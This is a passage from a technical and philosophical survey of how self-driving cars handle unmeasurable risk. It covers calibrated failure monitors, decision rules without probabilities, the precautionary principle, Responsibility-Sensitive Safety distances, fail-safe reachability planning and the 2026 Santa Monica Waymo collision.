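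Without calibration, the two models flagged only 4.6% and 39.1% of the unsafe paths. Marques and colleagues used conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold, aiming to catch 90% of them. They calibrated safe and unsafe cases separately, because unsafe ones were rarer, and gave more weight to past scenes whose embeddings were similar to the current scene's. On 15,321 images from new scenarios, the calibrated monitors caught 89.6% and 88.4% of the unsafe paths, but also flagged 51.8% and 44.5% of the safe ones.

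Calibration moved the threshold but couldn't make the models much better at telling safe paths from unsafe ones. The models' internal states held more useful information than their answers. When Marques and colleagues based the score on the answers instead of on a simple classifier that read the internal states, the monitors flagged at least 95.6% of safe paths. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for robot arms, where simple readings of the control model's internal state did as well as or better than monitors built on a separate vision-language model, without the computation that model requires.

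### Why a cautious fallback lowered the driving score

Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, measured both how well a monitor detects failures and what happens when a car acts on its alarms. Their planner rates possible paths through recorded traffic. The monitor sorts 100 of the paths into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right, adds up the ratings for each direction, and converts the totals into shares *p*. The score is the entropy of the shares:

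H = −Σ p ln p

The score is zero if the planner gives all its weight to one direction and ln 5, or about 1.61, if it divides the weight equally among all five. Sima and colleagues set the alarm threshold at half the maximum, about 0.8. If the planner divides its weight equally between two directions, the score is only 0.69, so the monitor raises no alarm even if one of the two leads into oncoming traffic.

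The monitor caught 62.8% of failures, which the researchers defined as scenes where the planner's driving score was zero. Failures made up 15.6% of the scenes, and the monitor classified 73.6% of all scenes correctly. These percentages imply that in 1,000 scenes it would catch 98 failures, miss 58 and raise about 206 false alarms. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have classified 84.4% of the scenes correctly, so accuracy is a poor way to judge a monitor when failures are uncommon.

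Sima and colleagues also tested a fallback that replaced the planned path with one of 20 preset safe paths whenever the monitor raised an alarm. The average driving score fell from 90.3 to between 63 and 66, depending on which of four uncertainty scores the monitor used. Progress along the route, which makes up a large part of the driving score, fell from 86.5 to below 15. The safety components improved. With the entropy score, for example, the measure for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.4 to 99.7 because the car hardly moved. The test did not simulate how other drivers would react to a nearly stationary car.

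The detection and fallback results are hard to reconcile. If 15.6% of scenes scored zero, the average score could be at most 84.4, but the planner averaged 90.3. The detection result also implies alarms in about 30% of scenes, which is too few to cut average progress below about 56. The two tests may have used different scenes or settings, so the detection rates do not show how often the fallback took over.

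### Ten false alarms for each true one

The scenes in these tests contained far more failures than ordinary driving does. Suppose that one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million scenes, the results are:

| Scenes | Number | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

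About 9% of the alarms (95 of 1,095) are genuine. If each scene lasts ten seconds, the car has a false alarm about every 2.8 hours and a true one about every 29 hours. Raising the catch rate to 100% would hardly change the share of genuine alarms. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

Marques and colleagues tested two calibrated monitors, and the better one wrongly flagged 44.5% of safe paths. If one path in 1,000 led to a collision, that monitor would raise about 500 false alarms for each true one.

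Requiring two monitors to agree could reduce false alarms. If two monitors with the rates in the example made independent errors, they would both flag about 90 of the 100 unfamiliar scenes and only one of the familiar ones. But low sun or heavy rain could cause a false alarm in both, and both may miss the same unfamiliar scene. Waiting for a second alarm from the same monitor has the same problem and also uses up braking distance.

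The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how the car responds to them. Easing off the throttle every 2.8 hours would be a minor nuisance, but stopping in traffic that often could be dangerous.

### Failures that raise no alarm

An ensemble detects an error only if its models disagree. Ten networks with independent errors would rarely all be wrong at once, but networks trained on the same data often make the same mistake. If the training data contain no pedestrians away from crosswalks, all ten may learn that people cross only there, even if they started training with different random weights.

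The models also usually receive the same inputs. In the highway experiment, the networks received the vehicles' positions, speeds and lane changes, but nothing about the road surface, so black ice would not have caused them to disagree until the truck began to slide. Using different sensors or training data can reduce this problem, but adding more copies of the same model cannot.

The other limit is that a measured catch rate applies only to the types of unfamiliar scene used in the test. If one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, finding 100 of them means searching about a million scenes, so researchers usually create the unfamiliar scenes themselves. Hoel and colleagues chose a stopped vehicle, oncoming traffic and a speeding car. Filos and colleagues chose turns, hills and roundabouts. Marques and colleagues used scenarios with hard braking, pedestrians on the road and walls. If a monitor catches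 95 out of 100 fallen trees and stray animals, its catch rate for floodwater is still unknown. Engineers can get a fairer estimate by leaving one type of scene out while they set the threshold and then testing the monitor on it, but they can do this only with types that someone has thought of.

Some newer driving systems lack even this kind of test. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of driving models that use language, found that current evaluations omit run-time detection of out-of-distribution scenes. Some of these models save time by using language reasoning only in scenes that seem to need it. Choosing those scenes amounts to guessing which are unfamiliar, and the survey reports that developers have not checked these guesses against any measure of how far a scene differs from the training data.

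## Choosing an action without a probability

After a monitor flags a collision probability as unreliable, the planner still has to control the brakes, throttle and steering. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing an action without a probability, and the unidentified shape in the road is a convenient case for comparing them.

The car is travelling at 12 metres per second and can go on, slow down or stop. Let *p* be the chance that going on ends in a collision. Suppose the expected losses, in arbitrary units, are:

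- going on: 1000*p*
- slowing: 0.3 + 100*p*
- stopping: 2

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a collision at full speed counts as a loss of 1,000. Slowing adds a loss of 0.3 for the delay, but it cuts the expected collision loss to a tenth of its full-speed value, because the car may recognise the shape in time or hit it more gently. Stopping adds a loss of 2 for the delay, whatever the shape turns out to be.

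### When the planner knows *p*

The standard rule is to minimise expected loss, which is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. Going on has a lower expected loss than slowing when 1000*p* is less than 0.3 + 100*p*, which is when *p* is below 0.3/900, or about 0.00033. Above that, slowing has the lowest expected loss until *p* reaches 0.017, and stopping has the lowest at higher values.

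In the version of the scene where 200 of 10,000 similar shapes had proved solid, *p* was 0.02. The expected loss was 20 for going on, 2.3 for slowing and 2 for stopping, so the car should stop, although slowing is almost as good. The planner rarely needs an exact value of *p*, because slowing is the best action for every *p* between 0.00033 and 0.017, a range of about fifty to one.

### When the planner knows a range

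Now suppose the evidence shows only that *p* lies between 0.0001 and 0.01. The table gives the losses for this range and for complete ignorance, along with each action's largest regret. Regret is an action's loss minus the loss of the best action for the same *p*.

| Evidence about *p* | Measure | Going on | Slowing | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | Loss | 0.1 to 10 | 0.31 to 1.3 | 2 |
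| 0.0001 to 0.01 | Largest regret | 8.7 | 0.21 | 1.9 |
| 0 to 1 | Loss | 0 to 1,000 | 0.3 to 100.3 | 2 |
| 0 to 1 | Largest regret | 998 | 98.3 | 2 |

With the known range, slowing has an expected loss of at most 1.3, so it is better than stopping for every possible *p* and the planner can rule stopping out. It can't choose between going on and slowing in the same way, because going on is better at the bottom of the range (0.1 against 0.31) and much worse at the top (10 against 1.3).

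Two rules formalise this kind of elimination. Maximality keeps an action unless another action is better for every *p* in the range. E-admissibility keeps an action only if it is best for at least one *p* in the range. Here, continuing and slowing both remain as options under either rule.

Maximality and E-admissibility can disagree when there are three or more actions. Suppose slowing cost 1.9 + 100*p* instead. Maximality would still keep it, because it would beat stopping at the bottom of the range and going on at the top. E-admissibility would reject it, because it would never be the best of the three. Going on would be better for *p* below 0.002, and stopping would be better from 0.002 upwards.

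*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an argument for the stricter rule that also applies here. A car that continued in one case out of ten, chosen at random, and stopped in the rest would have an expected loss of 1.8 + 100*p*, which is 0.1 less than the expected loss from slowing, whatever the value of *p*. Nobody would want a car to behave like this, but the comparison shows that slowing would be a poor choice given those losses.

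With the original losses, both rules leave the car with two actions, but it can carry out only one. Minimax loss selects slowing, the action with the smallest maximum loss (1.3). Minimax regret also selects slowing, because it has the smallest maximum regret (0.21).

In this example, the loss from each action either rises with *p* or stays the same, so minimax loss gives the same answer as treating the upper limit as the true probability. Minimax regret depends on the lower limit too, because it also counts what the car gives up by being careful when the shape is harmless.

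### When the planner knows nothing about *p*

Under ignorance, *p* can be anything from 0 to 1. Each of the three actions is best for some value of *p*, so maximality and E-admissibility eliminate none of them. Minimax loss and minimax regret both select stopping, which has a maximum loss of 2 and a maximum regret of 2.

Under either minimax rule, a car facing the same losses should slow if it knows the range of the collision probability and stop if it knows nothing about the probability. A planner given 0.005 as a stand-in in both cases would slow in both.

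More evidence can change the car's action. After *N* comparable shapes that all proved harmless, Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, with *s* = 2, gives an upper limit of 2/(*N* + 2) on the probability that the shape ahead is harmful. Under minimax loss, the car would stop if it had fewer than 116 such records, slow down once it had 116, and go on only after about 6,000. A Bayesian who started from a uniform prior would use 1/(*N* + 2) and make the same changes after 57 records and about 3,000. In this scene, the philosophical dispute between the two methods changes the amount of data needed by a factor of two. Whether the recorded shapes are comparable with the one ahead could easily matter more.

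Minimax loss and minimax regret can select different actions. If *p* lies between 0 and 0.03, the loss from slowing could be as high as 3.3, so minimax loss selects stopping. But the largest regret is 1.3 from slowing and 2 from stopping, so minimax regret selects slowing. A designer who prefers minimax regret accepts a somewhat worse outcome if the shape is solid in return for fewer unnecessary stops.

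### Equal weights and the pessimism weight

Another approach is to supply the missing probability with Laplace's rule, which gives every possibility equal weight. If the possibilities are "solid" and "harmless", *p* is 0.5, and the expected losses are 500 for going on, 50.3 for slowing and 2 for stopping, so the car stops. How the designer divides up the possibilities matters little here, because the car would slow instead only if the designer listed at least 58 harmless possibilities for one solid one.

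The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism in 1951. The designer picks a pessimism weight, *α*, between 0 and 1. Each action's score is *α* times its largest loss plus (1 − *α*) times its smallest. Under ignorance, the scores are:

- going on: 1000*α*
- slowing: 0.3 + 100*α*
- stopping: 2

These are the original formulas with *α* in place of *p*. The car goes on if *α* is below 0.00033, slows if it is between that and 0.017, and stops if it is higher. A designer who considered 0.1 fairly optimistic would get a car that always stopped. Although *α* replaces the missing probability, it describes how pessimistic the designer is and not the road. The designer could easily adjust *α* until the car drove smoothly, but that would be the same as guessing *p*.

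### When stopping may cost 200

The calculations so far assumed that stopping causes a loss of 2. Suppose the car also knows little about the traffic behind it, so the loss from stopping could be anywhere from 2 to 200. If the car is ignorant of *p*, the largest possible losses are 1,000 for going on, 100.3 for slowing and 200 for stopping, so minimax loss selects slowing. Minimax regret also selects slowing, because the largest regrets are 998, 98.3 and 200 respectively.

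With these values, Hurwicz's rule never selects stopping, because the score for stopping, 2 + 198*α*, is higher than the score for slowing at every weight *α*.

A default action is cautious only if its own harms have a low enough upper bound. In this example, stopping is the minimax choice only while its worst-case loss is below 100.3. The same condition applies to slowing, since a driver behind may hit a car that slows unexpectedly. If all three actions could end in an equally bad crash and nothing more were known, their worst-case losses would be equal and minimax would give the planner no basis for choosing among them.

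### Harsanyi's objection

Minimax loss is the same rule as maximin, which chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The economist Harsanyi (1975) argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that this rule leads to absurd decisions. In his example, a New Yorker is offered a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The plane might crash, so the worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death, and maximin selects the New York job however small the chance of a crash and however much better the Chicago job is. Anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street, because a car might hit them.

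A car that applied the rule to outcomes would be just as impractical. It would stop for every drifting leaf, even if *p* were known to be one in a billion, because going on could still end in a collision with a loss of 1,000.

Harsanyi's underlying objection to maximin is that behaviour should not depend entirely on an unlikely event, however unlikely. He accepts that maximin sometimes gives reasonable decisions, but only where it recommends roughly what expected utility would. The scene under ignorance can be such a case. If *p* is above 0.017, minimising expected loss and minimax both recommend stopping. They differ only if the designer has some reason to put *p* lower, and the range for *p* should arguably have reflected that reason already.

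### Worst cases over probabilities

One reply is to apply the rule to probabilities instead of outcomes. The planner calculates each action's expected loss under every probability that the evidence allows, then compares the actions by their largest expected loss. The calculations above treated the range from 0.0001 to 0.01 this way. In the job example, suppose that death is a loss of 1,000,000, the dull job is a loss of 10, and the chance of a crash is known to be at most one in a million. The Chicago job then has an expected loss of at most 1, compared with 10 for the dull job, so the New Yorker should take the flight.

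Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived this rule from axioms. They began with a two-urn version of Ellsberg's experiment, in which people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 black and 50 red balls rather than one with an unknown mix, whichever colour they bet on.

The usual theory rules this out with an independence axiom. If someone prefers one option to another, they must keep that preference when a lottery might replace either option, with equal probability, with the same third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when the third option pays the same whatever happens. Their weaker axiom allows a preference for hedging. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or red from the unknown urn has a one-half chance of winning, however many balls of each color it holds. A second axiom, uncertainty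 aversion, requires that such a mixture of two equally attractive options be at least as good as either.

These axioms, together with more familiar requirements such as a consistent ranking of all options, are equivalent to the rule. A person satisfies them all if and only if they choose as if they had a set of probabilities and judged every option by its lowest expected utility over that set.

The theorem answers the objection that the rule is incoherent, but it doesn't show that a car ought to use it. The theorem assumes uncertainty aversion, which someone who doesn't mind betting on an urn of unknown composition has no reason to accept. It also derives its set of probabilities from the agent's choices, so the set may not match what the evidence supports. Other rules have their own axioms, and *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) provides them for maximality and E-admissibility.

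*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines two of these rules in a way that suits the car. It calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. With *p* between 0.0001 and 0.01, slowing rather than stopping is rational in both senses, but slowing rather than going on is only subjectively rational. An engineer could defend the first preference to anyone who accepts the losses and the range of *p*, but would have to defend the second as a decision to be cautious.

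Taking the worst case over probabilities instead of outcomes does not help when the car knows nothing about the collision probability. As Troffaes notes, the rule then becomes plain maximin again, because one of the allowed probabilities makes the worst outcome certain, and Harsanyi's objection applies in full. The best protection is some evidence for an upper limit on the probability, even a rough one.

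### Choosing again every tenth of a second

The rules above cover a single decision. A planner that replans ten times a second makes a long series of decisions, over which a worst-case rule can give odd results. Troffaes reports that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued against the worst-case rule for this reason.

The earlier example of a driver whose headlight signal the car cannot interpret shows what can go wrong. The probability that the driver would yield was 0.5 before the signal, but could be anything from 0 to 1 after it. Suppose entering the junction leads to a loss of 10 if the driver doesn't yield and no loss otherwise, while waiting leads to a loss of 6. Before the signal, entering has an expected loss of 5, so the car should enter. After the signal, the largest expected loss from entering is 10, so the car should wait.

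The planner's choice will therefore change whatever it observes, and this is predictable in advance. By its current figures, ignoring the driver's headlights is better than observing them, and it would accept an extra loss of up to 1 to avoid observing them. A planner that minimizes expected loss under a single prior never has this problem, because free information cannot increase its expected loss.

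A designer can avoid this problem by choosing a complete policy before the trip, such as "enter regardless of the signal", and judging the policy as a whole. This is manageable for a few foreseen situations but much harder for a planner that has to consider every sequence of sensor readings. A simpler precaution is to prevent the car from abandoning a manoeuvre when a probability range widens, unless the new reading is evidence of danger.

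### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which regulators have debated for decades, is the view that they should at least sometimes act on a danger that nobody has proved or measured. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

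Experience gives a strong argument for acting before a hazard is proven. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of a hazard whose link to disease was established too late to prevent severe harm. Waiting for proof will repeat that mistake whenever the harm comes first. In the road scene, the car may not have conclusive proof that the shape is solid until they collide.

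The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option. If possible harm is enough to rule out an action, the principle rules out both regulating and not regulating, since either might hurt somebody. A car faces the same problem when it cannot put an upper limit on the harm that stopping might cause. Defenders reply that Sunstein attacks an extreme version, since most versions require a serious threat, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. The reply is fair, but it requires comparing those dangers, which is difficult when neither has a probability.

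The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, limits the principle to cases that meet four conditions:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
2. The decision-maker cares little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

With a stopping cost of 2, the scene meets all the conditions, because the car loses only a little time by stopping and a person lying in the road is a realistic possibility. If stopping could cost 200, the guaranteed minimum is no longer acceptable, and the case for maximin fails. The fourth condition keeps the car from stopping for merely imagined dangers, but it requires judging which dangers are plausible, which is already a crude judgement of probability.

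Critics also call the principle redundant. The philosopher Greg Bognar compares Gardiner's version with a rule that assigns equal probabilities to unknown outcomes and then maximises expected utility. In the scene, equal probabilities and minimax loss lead to the same action, but they can differ in other cases. If stopping had a loss of 60 and *p* were unknown, slowing would have an expected loss of 50.3 under equal probabilities. That rule would therefore select slowing, while minimax loss would still select stopping.

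The most useful version for software may be what Per Sandin and colleagues call a precautionary default, an assumption that regulators use until they have better information. For example, toxicologists commonly divide a dose that proved acceptable in animals by 100 to set a limit for people. Regulators can act on the assumption without claiming that it is true of the substance. Similarly, a planner can treat an unidentified shape as solid while the perception software still records it as unidentified. If the software recorded "solid" instead, the false label could end up in the training data, and a later module might add a second safety margin to a value that already included one.

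The debate over the precautionary principle has moved on from the early "skepticism and scorn" described in *Precautionary Principle* (Munthe, 2020). In an earlier book, Munthe concluded that decision-makers need a policy with a proper degree of precaution rather than a single principle. For a car, someone has to set that degree by choosing how large a loss to assign to each outcome.

### Who bears a risk that nobody can measure

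Adding up the losses in one figure hides who suffers them. In the scene, the passengers and the drivers behind suffer most of the losses from stopping. If the shape is a person who has fallen, that person suffers most of the losses from going on, and they haven't agreed to the trip or gained anything from it.

Expected loss does not reflect how risk is distributed among people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk gives the example of a choice between exposing one person to a 0.9 chance of death and exposing a hundred people to a 0.01 chance each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so minimizing expected deaths means exposing the one person to the 0.9 chance, which many people would consider unfair.

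A theory based on rights has the opposite difficulty. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates a person's rights. If any increase in the probability violates them, nobody may drive. A fixed limit, such as one in a million, seems arbitrary to someone who holds that stealing even a penny violates a right. A limit also can't be applied when *p* is unknown, because there is no value to compare with it. If the range of *p* is known, a regulator could at least require that its upper end be acceptable.

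Requiring consent does not solve the problem either, because any one resident could then keep all cars out of town. Rawls and Harsanyi instead imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. Rawls gave them no probabilities and concluded that they would use maximin, while Harsanyi gave them an equal chance of being anyone and concluded that they would maximise expected utility. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement comes from different moral ideals, not a technical mistake. If so, the street-crossing example counts against maximin as a rule for everyday decisions, but it doesn't settle how to treat the people a decision puts at risk.

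The encyclopedia's own proposal, which draws on the work of the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people's actions. Others may override this right if the risk is part of a fair system that also benefits the person exposed to it. Ordinary driving can meet this condition, because people who put each other at risk on the road all gain the freedom to drive. The benefit is less obvious for a pedestrian who never uses a driverless taxi company's cars, but she could still gain if those cars injured fewer pedestrians than the traffic they replaced.

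A company can measure whether they do, even when it cannot estimate *p* for a particular shape. The rate of injuries per million kilometres includes injuries from encounters for which the car had no usable estimate. But an average can hide a higher rate for some groups, such as people lying in the road or wheelchair users, so the records need to be detailed enough to show those differences.

A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners who met at Wingspread in the United States in 1998 put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. One practical reason, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a company has an incentive not to look for harm if it may operate until somebody else proves it. This matters for driverless cars because the operator holds the sensor logs, and a pedestrian has no comparable record of how often a car drove on without knowing what was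 ahead.

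## Driving within worst-case limits

A planner can manage without a collision probability if its designers set limits, called worst-case bounds, on what other road users might do. For example, instead of estimating how likely the driver ahead is to brake hard, it can assume that the driver may brake at up to 8 m/s² at any moment, and keep enough distance to stop if that happens. It also needs no probability for hidden traffic, only a limit on how fast a hidden road user could be moving. The reasoning resembles minimax, except that the planner considers only the worst behaviour that its designers think reasonable.

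### A safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that turns four common-sense rules of driving into formulas. Under these rules, a driver should keep a safe distance from the car in front, give cars alongside enough room to respond, avoid a crash even with the right of way, and take care near places that could hide somebody.

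The first rule sets a minimum gap between a car and its leader, the car ahead. The derivation assumes that the leader suddenly brakes as hard as the limit allows. Meanwhile, the following car speeds up for the whole of its response time and then brakes only as hard as its designers can count on. The minimum gap is the distance the following car covers before it stops, minus the distance the leader covers:

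d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here *v* is the following car's speed, *u* is the leader's speed and *ρ* is the response time. The following car accelerates at *a* during the response time and then brakes at *b*, while the leader brakes at *B*. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The following car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time, then brakes at 4 m/s².

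| Term | Distance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| vρ | 10.0 m | Travel at the original speed during the response time |
| ½aρ² | 0.25 m | Extra travel from speeding up |
| (v + aρ)² / 2b | 55.1 m | Braking from 21 m/s to a stop |
| −u² / 2B | −25.0 m | The leader's own stopping distance |
| Total | 40.4 m | Minimum gap |

Because the leader brakes harder, comparing where the two cars stop is enough. Once the following car is faster than the leader, it stays faster until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

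Changing one value at a time gives very different gaps:

| Changed value | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| Leader brakes at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Leader is travelling at 18 m/s | 45.1 m |
| Response time is 0.6 s | 43.5 m |
| Following car brakes at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |

Most of the original 40.4 m therefore comes from assuming that the car brakes only half as hard as its leader. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous scenarios for testing, notes that RSS distances can overestimate the distance a car needs to avoid a collision in a near miss. In this example, a car that did not speed up and braked as hard as its leader would need only 10 m.

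Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only if the sideways distance is also too short, since otherwise cars in neighbouring lanes would have to stay 40 m apart. If a situation becomes dangerous because the gap ahead is too short, the following car must start braking at *b* or harder within the response time. Where another driver's route is unclear, the car checks every possible route. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following these rules would never be responsible for a collision, as RSS defines responsibility.

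*VLM-CASE* (2026) adapts the formula by tying the car's assumed braking to road grip and adding a margin for poor visibility. The margin grows with speed and disappears when visibility is perfect. In the example, if ice cut the following car's braking to 3 m/s², the gap would grow to 58.8 m. If ice limited the leader to the same braking, the gap would be only 17.1 m. The planner can use the shorter gap only if it can rule out that the leader is on a dry patch.

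*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving software that runs partly outside the car. Network delay adds to the response time, and an extra 0.1 s requires about 3 m more distance in the example above.

### Every place another road user could be

A reachable set is a more general tool than a following distance. It contains every position that a road user could occupy at a given moment without exceeding the assumed limits. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s². After one second, it will be between 7.5 m and 12.5 m further along the road, and after two seconds, between 10 m and 30 m, so the set will have grown from 5 m to 20 m long.

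In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) compared the space other road users could reach within assumed limits with the space the automated car would occupy on its planned path. If the two never overlap, the path is safe as long as everyone stays within those limits. They demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

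The sets grow so quickly that a planner checking several seconds ahead may have to reject nearly every path. Fail-safe planning addresses this problem by keeping a verified escape path ready, usually one that ends in a stop. Magdici and Althoff, in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, developed an early version. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, extended the idea so that the car could stay on its intended path for longer. In each planning cycle:

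1. An ordinary planner proposes a comfortable path, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The verifier computes every position they could legally reach.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car could certainly still avoid a collision by braking or swerving.
4. It plans an escape from that point to a state in which the car can remain safe, such as standing still in a suitable place.
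5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the new path. Otherwise it continues on the path from the previous cycle, which already has an escape at the end.

The safety proof works by induction. The car starts at a standstill and never replaces a verified path with an unverified one, so if a check fails, it can always follow an earlier verified escape path. Any planner can propose the new path, including a learned one that gives no usable probabilities.

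The guarantee covers what *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls legal safety, meaning the car must never cause an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

Later designs changed how the escape fits into the planner. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires every driving behaviour to supply an escape path along with its intended path, and checks the escape against worst-case positions. Taş, Brusius and Stiller (2023), in *Decision-theoretic MPC*, chose full braking as the escape and adjusted the main path to keep that escape available. They handled errors in the measured position and speed by limiting the collision probability, so their planner still depends partly on a probability model.

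### Testing the escape path

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 experiments with a BMW test vehicle. In one, they deliberately used a bad planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. It accelerated the car to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle and did not react to the dummy. The verifier switched to the escape path, and the car stopped directly in front of the dummy.

In a second scenario, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the car swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the researchers timed a simulated pedestrian's movement to make the car swerve into the next lane. The car stayed safe in all 127 experiments. This is good evidence that a real vehicle can follow the computed escapes, but the test scenes were simple.

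They tested how often the verifier would intervene in denser traffic by recording four human-driven trips near Munich in March 2019, each covering 17 km in about 23 minutes. Afterwards, the software repeatedly checked whether it could verify what the driver was doing. On the trip with the most interventions, it could not do so in 101 of 6,157 checks, or 1.64%. Pek and Althoff examined each case by hand. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they give.

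| Reason the check failed | Checks | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Great uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| Software lacked the right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| Solver failed to find an escape path | 14 | No |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | No |

More than half of the interventions were therefore unnecessary, though most came from software gaps that engineers could fix. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. Because a person was driving, the trips could not show how other drivers would have responded to the software's braking.

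Extreme caution also slows the car down. In the parked-truck simulation by Wang and colleagues, braking for every hidden risk made the trip take about a third longer.

### Speed limits set by visibility

A worst-case planner can treat the edge of its view as a place where a stationary obstacle might appear. It then has to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance *d* that it can see to be clear. With response time *ρ* and braking *b*, the highest safe speed is

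v = b(√(ρ² + 2d/b) − ρ)

A car that responds in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² may travel at up to about 12.8 m/s (46 km/h) if it must stop within 20 m, and up to about 7.2 m/s (26 km/h) if it must stop within 8 m.

The car must also assume a maximum speed for hidden road users who can move. Under RSS, a car pulling out of a car park with a blocked view assumes that a vehicle could be approaching just out of sight. On a street with a 30 km/h limit, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest assuming a speed of up to 60 km/h. The car edges out slowly enough to allow for a vehicle at that speed, and its view improves as it moves forward.

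Children behind parked cars are a harder case because they can appear very close to the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a child who runs out at 10 km/h and becomes visible only when the car is less than 0.3 m short of the child's path. They say the child needs about 15 m to stop. Their formula and pedestrian limits give just over 5 m, which is still enough to put the child in the path of a car passing 5 m from the parked cars. To stop in time, the car would have to drive at less than 1 m/s, which they call "too defensive" and unlike normal human driving.

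They therefore relaxed the rule for such streets. Under the relaxed rule, the car is not responsible for hitting a hidden pedestrian if it does not speed up after the pedestrian appears, brakes at the required rate once the response time is over, and has a lower average speed than the pedestrian from that first appearance to the collision.

Under the resulting limit, a car that passes *x* metres to the side of the hiding place may drive no faster than the speed from which it could stop in *x* metres. With the same response time and braking as before, that speed is about 5.3 m/s (19 km/h) when *x* is 5 m and 1.6 m/s when *x* is 1 m. At 5 m, the relaxed rule allows more than five times the strict speed, but the car may now hit the child.

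### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The unoccupied car was travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) past a queue of five vehicles in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, and a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier.

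Waymo said in a statement on its website on 28 January that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The company also said that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*). According to Waymo's own model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

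Waymo's comparison appears to take the car's approach speed as given. But the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the car approached cautiously enough, given that it was near a school at drop-off time with children nearby.

With a response time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², a car needs about 8.6 m to stop from 17 mph and about 16 m from the posted limit of 25 mph. The NTSB's account does not give the distance at which the girl first became visible, the car's response time or its braking rate. These stopping distances are therefore not enough to determine what speed would have prevented the collision or who was at fault. In September 2026, the NTSB's page still listed only preliminary facts and no probable cause.

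### Who chooses the limits?

A worst-case guarantee holds only while other road users stay within the assumed limits. Suppose a car keeps the 40.4 m gap from the first example, but the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. If the following car responds no better than the formula assumes, it will hit the car ahead at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h).

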